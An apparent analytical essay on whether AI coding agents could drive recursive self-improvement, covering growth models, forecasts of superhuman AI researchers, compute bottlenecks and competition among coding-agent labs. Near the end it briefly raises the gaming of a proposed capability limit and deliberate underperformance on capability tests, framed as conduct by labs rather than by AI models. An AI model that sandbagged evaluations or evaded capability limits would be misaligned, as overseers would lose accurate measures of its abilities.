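Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. AI could make a lab's research 1.6 times as fast without necessarily making it keep accelerating. For coding skill alone to drive the loop, each gain in coding would have to speed up research enough to bring the next gain sooner, even though people still did everything else at their old pace. Whether that can happen depends on how the parts of research depend on one another.

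### When research needs every step

The simplest assumption is that research needs all of its steps in fixed proportions. A lab can't run an experiment that nobody has designed, and a good design is useless until someone writes the code. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup in this case. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

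$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose coding takes up 40 days of a 100-day project and agents do it ten times as fast. The project then takes 64 days, with 60 days of other work and four of coding, so the speedup is 100/64, or 1.56. Even if coding were instant, the other work would still take 60 days, so the speedup could not exceed 1.67. If agents could do 80 of the 100 days' work ten times as fast, the project would take 28 days, a speedup of 3.57.

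The first improvement in coding provides most of the possible gain. Once agents are ten times as fast, coding accounts for only four of the 64 days, and another tenfold improvement makes the project just 6% faster. A lab whose models improved only at coding would therefore get less from each new model, and the gains would not compound into a self-improvement loop. To keep accelerating, the lab needs *p* to grow.

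*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a growth model around this difference. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power by η%, which resembles a higher *s*. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%, which resembles a higher *p*. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, the ceiling on the overall speedup is 1/(1 − *p*), so cutting the human-only share from 60% to 30% doubles the ceiling from 1.67 to 3.33. An agent that learns to interpret results can therefore help a lab more than one that writes the same code twice as fast.

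### When code can replace judgment

Fixed proportions are probably too strict. A researcher who can't tell which of ten ideas is best can have agents implement all ten and look at the results, so plentiful coding makes up for some scarce judgment. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which a number σ measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers divide their time between coding and other work in the best possible way, the CES version of the speedup is

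$$\text{speedup} = \left[\,p\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-p)\,\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 the formula becomes *s<sup>p</sup>*. For a lab where coding was originally 40% of the work, the speedups are:

| σ | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
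| 1 | 2.51 | 6.31 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.60 | 40.6 | No limit |

If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, and faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the speedup has no limit. The highest speedup in the table is about three times the lowest when coding is ten times as fast, and about 25 times the lowest when coding is 100 times as fast. Models that give fairly similar estimates for today's labs can therefore give very different ones for the future.

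But testing ten ideas instead of one takes enough chips to run ten experiments, so coding skill can't often replace judgment unless the lab has computing power to spare.

### From automated coder to automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats judgment as a separate stage in its forecasts. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with an "automated coder." The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

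In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Taste matters because chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. In the August forecast *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo both estimate that the best human researchers' taste is about four times as good as the median researcher's. If so, improving an AI's taste from median to top level would help about as much as quadrupling the number of experiments.

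The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher." At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In the third stage, these systems improve AI until it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So even this group, whose forecasts are among the fastest, doesn't expect coding skill to be enough without taste.

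The project originally used METR's time horizons to date the automated coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. In August, the AI Futures Project switched to giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait until uplift grows from *u*<sub>0</sub> to *u*\* is

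$$d \,\log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These estimates put the automated coder about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, close to what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date would be November 2027. The group suspected that employees exaggerate their own gains, but noted that a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated growth rate of uplift much less than its estimated level.

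### How the forecasts moved in late 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

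Starting from METR's rounded figure of a doubled pace, they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads | Late 2027 |
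| Continue the growth in speedup per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree fairly well, but their agreement is less reassuring because they all depend on data from one company, and two depend at least partly on its employees' self-reports. The February date is especially uncertain. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The runs that happened to match that speedup have unusual settings, and such a surprising result may mean that the model is wrong rather than that those settings are right. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date was later.

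Other readers of METR's report reached a range of conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became more skeptical in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), mainly because of what the findings leave out about chips.

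### Are chips the bottleneck?

The best-known attempt to answer this with data is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They model the quality of a lab's algorithms, *A*, which improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta\, A^{\phi}\, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the thinking done by people and AI, and *F* combines the two with the CES function. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

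Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace a human researcher and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. If thinking and computing power are substitutes (σ above 1), the growing workforce can cause explosive growth in *A* as long as φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements (σ below 1), the fixed number of chips limits what the extra researchers can do, and growth is explosive only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

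Even the favorable case for recursive self-improvement assumes AI that can do all of a researcher's thinking, which a lab with only excellent coding agents wouldn't have.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and labs used far more of it per employee. This suggests that labs could substitute computing power for researchers, and the estimate was 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the best model became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When they assumed that research depends on the number of such large experiments, their estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking would not advance research unless labs also ran more large experiments.

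I wouldn't put much weight on either estimate. They come from 27 annual observations, and labs don't usually publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same level for every lab and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. That is below 1, where their own model makes an explosion implausible, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

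Labs may be able to avoid the bottleneck with smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model predicts what will happen at full size, a lab can test a thousand ideas with the compute that one full-size run would need. A fixed ratio wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, because large numbers of AI researchers would eventually use up those experiments too. But AI that kept getting better at learning from small runs would keep easing the bottleneck. More efficient training code helps less than one might expect, because a lab can use the compute it saves to train a bigger model, which makes near-frontier experiments bigger too.

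*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that labs can also run short of chips for running the AI researchers and for training the finished model. The AI Futures Project added the training limit to its forecasting model in August, because a better training method has no effect until the lab trains a model with it. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

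Anthropic's acceleration provides a more recent test. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but training compute excludes the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

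This is the σ = 1 case, in which neither input sets a ceiling. Doubling the computing power for experiments makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast, and Tadepalli estimates a factor of 1.24 for overall capabilities. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while METR attributes 80%.

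The same formula casts doubt on the large speedups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, the company would be willing to give up 91% of its experimental computing power to keep its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and their median answer was 30%. Losing 30% of the chips multiplies progress by 0.7<sup>0.45</sup>, or 0.85, and researchers would need to be only about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it.

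Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures showing that the company added them. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data and, Lorica reports, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered and rejected the same possibility.

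### Do better algorithms bring the next ones sooner?

A loop can also slow down because ideas get harder to find. If labor can replace computing power and AI does all the research, the time each doubling of *A* takes in Whitfill and Wu's model depends on φ + λ. If the first doubling takes 12 months and φ + λ is 1.2, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. If φ + λ is 0.8, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months, so progress slows even though the AI workforce doubles each time.

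Explosive growth in this sense can still be slow. With φ + λ at 1.2, it would take almost eight years for the number of doublings to become infinite, and physical constraints would surely intervene before then. A toy model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is much faster. According to Lifland and colleagues, it reaches superintelligence in about a year if a self-sustaining software loop exists.

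The evidence on that condition is mixed. Whitfill and Wu cite a survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that φ + λ could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic, estimating that the current loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argued partly from the lack of visible acceleration in progress, and METR's report, published several weeks later, weakens that argument. The report doesn't rule out that ideas are getting harder to find, because a lab can speed up for a while by adding chips and staff.

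### The case for a coding-led loop

Coding is probably the largest part of AI research that a lab can delegate today, though it may not be the most important. It also overlaps with other research work, since an agent that writes an experiment can usually run it, watch for failures and plot the results. OpenAI's agents have already moved from writing code to monitoring training runs. If this continues, *p* rises along with *s*, and a lab that started with 40% of its work in reach of agents could end up with 80%.

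Running more experiments can also make up for mediocre research taste. If the best researchers pick a winning idea four times as often as an agent does, the agent can find as many winners by testing four times as many ideas. In areas where small runs are informative, the extra tests might take very little compute. Agents can also try combinations of ideas that no researcher would have the patience to code.

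Finally, research taste may improve as models do. Training on one kind of work often helps with others, and debugging and science rely on similar habits, such as forming a guess and looking for evidence against it. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste with tasks that have checkable answers. In these results, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts.

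### The case against it

As agents take over coding, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the project. People still have to decide what to work on, notice when a result is too good to be true, and agree on which changes go into the next large training run. If these steps don't get faster, they soon determine almost the entire pace. Checking agents' work may even get slower, because more agents produce more work to check and better coding doesn't make an agent easier to trust. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring."

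Judgment is also hard to train because feedback is slow. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, each team produces only two graded examples a year. Labs can partly get around this by asking models to predict the results of past experiments. But that trains a model to choose among experiments somebody already thought worth running, which is the easier part of judgment. P-Zero's tasks may have the same limitation. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task without a checkable answer, the best result was borderline.

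Tadepalli also argues that if better internal models produced compounding gains, Google should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Google's Gemini 4 models instead caught up on public benchmarks, although its data on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Google has enormous computing power, however, so this may only show that any self-improvement loop is not yet strong enough to outweigh the effect of that computing power.

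The arguments in favor all depend on something besides coding. A larger *p* means that agents have learned to run and analyze experiments, brute-force testing needs chips, and transfer helps by improving judgment. Coding skill alone therefore seems unlikely to sustain recursive self-improvement. A lab that focused on coding could still start it if its models also gained judgment from that work, but nobody has good evidence on how quickly they do.

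### Observations that would separate the two views

Comparing a lab's progress with the computing power it uses for experiments could show whether AI labor can replace chips. Anthropic now publishes some figures on how it allocates computing power. If its models' progress kept accelerating while experimental compute grew no faster than before, labor would be replacing chips, as the optimists predict. If progress sped up only when growth in experimental compute did, Tadepalli's explanation would look more plausible. A lab could also test this directly by randomly assigning more agents to some teams and more chips to others. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials for this purpose.

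A lab could test taste fairly simply by collecting proposals for experiments from agents and researchers, hiding who wrote them, giving each the same computing budget, and comparing the improvements. The agents would have to do well on large training runs as well as small ones, because mistakes in choosing large runs are the most expensive and previous results help least with those choices.

How a lab's researchers spend their time would show whether Amdahl's law has started to limit progress. If they hardly write code anymore, spend nearly all their time planning and reviewing, and the pace of progress has leveled off, the remaining human steps are probably the bottleneck. If planning and reviewing also take less time with each new model, and the quality of decisions holds up, *p* is still rising. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.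 If a lab working at full speed still relied on people to choose its experiments in 2029, that would be strong evidence against those forecasts.

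## How the focus on coding shapes competition

Coding agents bring in a lot of money whether or not they lead to recursive self-improvement. The revenue pays for chips and training, and it encourages other labs to copy those earning it. Market data can help show whether labs are converging on coding or specializing in different areas, but some of the most quoted figures come from investors in the companies being ranked.

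### What coding earns, and who counted it

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that by September, companies were paying for AI coding tools at a rate of $34 billion a year. Chatbots and office assistants came next at $25 billion, and together with coding tools they made up 76% of spending on AI applications. Claude Code and Codex took about $24 billion of the coding spending, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Independent companies, such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, took the other $10 billion.

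Menlo, a venture capital firm, led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined another (Dataconomy, 2025). For Menlo's 2026 report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers in September (Yue 岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Menlo combined their answers with its own market analysis. It discloses its stake in Anthropic, but it published the report about a week after Anthropic filed to go public, when a flattering market share would have been especially useful.

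Estimates of total AI spending depend heavily on definitions. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four published estimates for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.48 trillion. Menlo now gives $33 billion for that year, less than it did in Menlo Ventures (2025). The rapid growth is more credible than the exact totals because Anthropic's accounts also show it. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports from the filing that the company's revenue from all its products, including coding, was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

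Menlo's $24 billion figure isn't broken down by lab. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that one company has most of the market, but the article's figures don't support this. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated Claude Code's annual rate at $15.1 billion on August 10, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Zimubang. If that rate still held in September, Claude Code had roughly 44% of the market and Codex roughly 26%.

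Other organizations get different rankings because they count different things. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, uses its customers' payments (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). VentureBeat surveyed which platforms companies build their agents on (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Enterprise Technology Research also ran a survey, which SaaStr summarizes. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts changes in public GitHub repositories that carry an agent's signature or another public sign of its work.

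| Collected by | What it measures | Result | Interest in the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on access to models for use in other software, September | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Ramp | Share of its business customers paying each lab, October | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | None disclosed |
| VentureBeat | Main platform for building agents, August | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | News outlet |
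| Enterprise Technology Research | Companies that use a lab's models and plan to continue, March | OpenAI 56%, Anthropic 48% | Research firm |
| Amplifying | Visible agent output on public GitHub, through November | Claude Code 83% | None disclosed |

The 83% exaggerates Claude Code's lead. Claude Code signs its work by default, while Codex does not label work it does on a user's own machine. Amplifying also counts individual changes (commits) together with pull requests, and Claude Code makes many commits for each pull request. Codex leads by 5.1 million to 4.2 million in pull requests that agents opened themselves. VentureBeat's survey covers tools for building agents of any kind, so a company could name OpenAI and still have all its programmers using Claude Code.

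Public data also misses most of the work inside large companies. A survey by a16z, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, still led in coding among large companies. Together, the figures suggest that Anthropic earns the most from coding and OpenAI is its closest rival, but they don't support a precise estimate of either company's market share.

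### The feedback loop

Some people in the industry think a lead in coding helps a lab extend that lead. In their view, when a lab trains a better coding model, developers switch to it. The lab uses the revenue to buy more chips and learns from the developers' sessions where the agent fails. It turns those failures into training tasks, trains a better model and attracts more developers. Companies also build their tests and review procedures around one agent, which Rojas thinks makes it expensive to switch to another.

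The data step is the most disputed. A member of Huawei Cloud's coding team told Zhao that Anthropic's agreements with Claude Code users let it collect their instructions, tests and code reviews, and that it trains its models on this data. Huawei sells a competing product, and its employee had no inside knowledge of Anthropic.

Anthropic's terms allow it to train on data from only some customers. Under consumer terms it announced in August 2025, it can train on chats and coding sessions from free and individual paid accounts if the user leaves the training setting on. Its commercial terms rule out training on the content of business customers, including those who connect their own software to its models. Similarly, OpenAI by default trains only on data from consumer accounts.

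This weakens the loop. Ramp's data suggest that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Businesses that large presumably buy on commercial terms, so the labs normally can't train on their highest-paying customers' work. The labs can still learn from hobbyists, customers' complaints and their own engineers, who use the agents all day, but the money probably matters more than the data.

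A lead in coding also has to outlast rivals' efforts to close it. If *L<sub>n</sub>* is the leader's advantage in model generation *n*, then

$$L_{n+1} = (1 + f - d)\,L_n$$

Here *f* is the fraction that the loop adds to the lead, and *d* is the fraction that rivals erase by copying the leader or spending their own money. With a lead of 10 points and an *f* of 0.3, the lead grows to 11 if *d* is 0.2 and shrinks to 8 if *d* is 0.5. The lead can therefore shrink while the loop is still working, because rivals may close the gap faster than the loop widens it.

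### OpenAI's recovery

Through the first half of 2026, the figures were largely consistent with the loop. In Menlo's surveys, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in spending on model access grew from 13 percentage points to 24 in a year. Claude Code's annual revenue rate rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June.

Claude Code's growth then slowed. In the four weeks to August 10, TickerTrends found growth of 5.2% for Claude Code and 20.8% for Codex. Codex had started 2026 with about 600,000 weekly users, and from January to March it had less than a quarter as many as Claude Code. It passed five million in June. Huxiu's (虎嗅) *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) attributes the rise to better models, a desktop app for managing several agents, free usage and a push beyond programmers, who by then made up only about 80% of users. In October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put Codex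 and ChatGPT Work together above 40 million weekly users. This figure isn't comparable with the five million because it includes ChatGPT Work, a product for office workers.

The models had changed as well. In April, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) wrote in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that OpenAI's coding models had not been world-class by most measures for about six months, but that GPT-5.5 had brought the company back to the frontier. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had early access to GPT-5.5, though its engineers had used Claude almost exclusively until then.

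OpenAI caught up during those six months, when a loop strong enough to lock in a leader should have left it further behind. But it could put Codex in front of ChatGPT's users, raise money, and move staff and computing power from other projects. A startup with one coding product couldn't have done the same. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop can be broken, but it doesn't show that a smaller company could do it.

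Google is a partial counterexample, because it has comparable resources and its share of spending on model access fell from 21% to 9%. But Menlo's survey ended on September 26, before Google released its Gemini 4 models, so Google's share could have recovered since.

Anthropic also kept its lead in revenue. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the same quarter. That could still have added less revenue than Anthropic gained, since Anthropic's increase was $5.2 billion and OpenAI's total revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion.

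Even so, Anthropic acted as if its lead were insecure. Dong 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, reported that within hours of OpenAI's announcement in July that its agents had passed seven million users, Anthropic extended a discount on Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. Anthropic's lead also depends on frequent new models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*, found that more than 80% of its revenue came from models no more than six months old. Many customers had probably just switched from an older Claude model, so this figure doesn't measure their willingness to leave Anthropic, but a few disappointing releases in a row could cost it revenue.

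### Open-weight rivals

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to Menlo, such models handled 19% of companies' tokens in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but received only 4% of spending, down from 6%. Price accounts for nearly all of the difference. Yue reports an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. With 19% of the tokens at the lower price and 81% at the higher one, the open models' share of spending is

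$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 4\%$$

Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi received 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American option, received 7%.

The makers of open models get little from the feedback loop. If a company runs Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot receives no payment or data, though the company may get both from users of a product it builds on the model. Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 in March, and Zhao reports that developers discovered in less than a day that it was based on Kimi K2.5. Cursor had trained it further and could improve it with feedback from its own users. A company can therefore use the feedback loop without training a frontier model from scratch, which makes the leaders' position harder to defend.

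Open models also limit what the leaders can charge. Kimi K3.1 Pro was effectively tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, so some customers have a serious alternative. Among Ramp's customers, the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one month. Kharazian expects new competitors to speed up the decline. Lower prices could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, which is part of the loop, even if they keep their customers.

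### Imitation or differentiation

One account is that every lab will pursue the same profitable skill, and market sizes make this plausible. Menlo values the coding market at $34 billion a year and the market for healthcare applications, excluding the labs' own apps, at $3.7 billion. If nine equally good labs split the coding market evenly, each would get $3.8 billion, slightly more than one lab would earn by taking the whole healthcare market.

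Latecomers earn less in real markets, because one or two products usually take most of the money and price wars reduce the total. At some point another lab would do better in a market other than coding. On the rival account, labs will therefore settle into niches, with one favored for code, another for science and a third for conversation.

Product launches mostly fit a pattern of labs imitating one another. Kan and colleagues found that major labs released at least one new coding model in every week of the three months before late April, and the announcements from Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu used similar language about agents and long tasks. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to be doing the same. Its share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, which Kharazian attributes partly to its work on coding. The labs have not divided software among themselves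 by programming language either. Claude Code leads in every language that Amplifying tracks, though the count favors agents that sign their work.

The models differ more in how they work. SemiAnalysis' engineers found that Claude was better at guessing what a user wanted and starting new projects, while Codex was better at careful reasoning about narrow problems. When they asked for a new data dashboard and supplied an old one as an example, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the homepage but made up many of the numbers, while GPT-5.5 left out the homepage but got far more of the data right. Some engineers started planning with Claude and then switching to Codex to solve the problem or fix bugs.

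These are impressions from one company in April, and both labs have released several models since. A difference of this kind can disappear with the next release, so it isn't much of a niche. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products are also becoming more alike, since both labs have moved from coding into office work and now sell to the same people.

In November 2025, Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* considered whether coding agents might become important enough for labs to permanently split their models into one line for code and another for everything else. OpenAI then had separate versions of GPT-5 for coding and general use, but its later general models took over the coding work. Labs are copying one another by adding coding to their general models, which leaves less room for a rival whose general model isn't also built for coding.

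Changes in AI spending could still lead the labs to diverge again. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, down from a peak in the summer. Customer support's share had risen to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks companies will often use cheap, fast models for that work, so the leaders in coding may have no advantage there.

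### Products that use a rival's models

In October, Google introduced Gemini Agent, an assistant for office work that can hand difficult tasks to Claude. A day earlier, Musk had announced that Grok Bot would choose among models from several companies, including Claude. In Google's own test results, Gemini 4 Argon scored 57.4% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zimubang's *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026). OpenAI offers a plugin that lets people use Codex inside Claude Code.

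Such products are some evidence for differentiation, since there is little reason to use two models that do the same things equally well. But Google could be using Claude simply because it is better at hard agent tasks, without Gemini having a niche of its own. Google also benefits when customers use Claude, because it owns part of Anthropic and already sold access to Claude through its cloud service. Google's stated reason was that the best model may change every few months. If so, a company that can switch between models is safer than one that depends on a single lab, even its own.

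Mixing models also weakens the feedback loop. When a Gemini Agent user gives Claude a job, Anthropic earns money for the tokens, but Google keeps the customer relationship and sees how the job fits into the user's other work. Through its plugin, OpenAI can try to win over Claude Code users without first persuading them to leave the program. An early lead protects a lab less as it becomes easier to switch models within one product.

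### Copying a rival's profile

Distillation is a more direct form of imitation. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and records its answers, including the commands it runs. The developer then trains a student model to give similar answers. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's level in skill *i* and *S<sub>i</sub>* the student's, a simple description of the result is

$$S_i' = S_i + e_i\,(T_i - S_i)$$

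where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of the gap that the training closes. Suppose the teacher scores 90 at coding and 70 at legal drafting, and the student scores 60 at both. If distillation closes half of each gap, the student ends up with 75 at coding and 65 at drafting. The developer used a balanced set of prompts, yet the student now leans toward coding because the teacher did. If all the prompts were about code, the student would score 75 and 60 and lean even further.

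Distillation can therefore spread one lab's priorities to labs that didn't choose them. But two models can have similar strengths without one being distilled from the other, because their labs may have trained them for the same profitable tasks.

Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of using hundreds of fake accounts to distill Claude. Zhao reports that several outside researchers doubted that distillation alone could explain the large improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K3. They gave more credit to its size (2.8 trillion parameters), reinforcement learning and engineering. Both claims could be true, since a lab could distill a rival's model and still achieve most of the improvement through its own work.

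The US government has made broader accusations. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

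Neither side has published enough to settle how much distillation contributed. A controlled test would train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models. In the formula for the leader's advantage, distillation raises *d*. The leader can't easily prevent distillation, because customers who buy access to a model can see its answers.

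### How a limit could push labs toward coding

The measures that labs use affect what they train their models to do. According to Kan and colleagues, Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. Its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better on that test. A limit on AI capabilities would create the opposite incentive, and labs would look for progress that didn't count toward the limit.

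On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity expresses the same thing as pretraining loss on a different scale:

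$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

The text has *N* tokens, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this measure is easy to game and would push labs toward reinforcement learning, whose effects it largely misses. Suppose a lab at the limit has another $1 billion to spend on training. More pretraining would lower its model's perplexity and break the agreement. Reinforcement learning could make the model a much better coding agent with little effect on how well it predicts ordinary text. Since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result,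 a limit meant to slow AI in general could make labs concentrate even more on software.

Anthropic has an interest in this debate, because the limit would apply to its own models too. But the argument follows from what perplexity measures. Labs can also shift a lot of their spending. Latent Space cites signs that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 already cost about as much to post-train as to pretrain in 2025.

The limit would still slow labs down somewhat. Better pretraining gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on, so a lab with a fixed base model might run out of tasks the model could learn from. Adding coding tests to the agreement would close one gap, but it could lead labs to deliberately underperform on those tests or move to skills that nobody measured. Any workable limit would need several measures of capability, including some tasks the labs hadn't seen, as well as broad participation.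 Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's public filing that the company won't slow down on its own.

### If a coding lead also speeds up research

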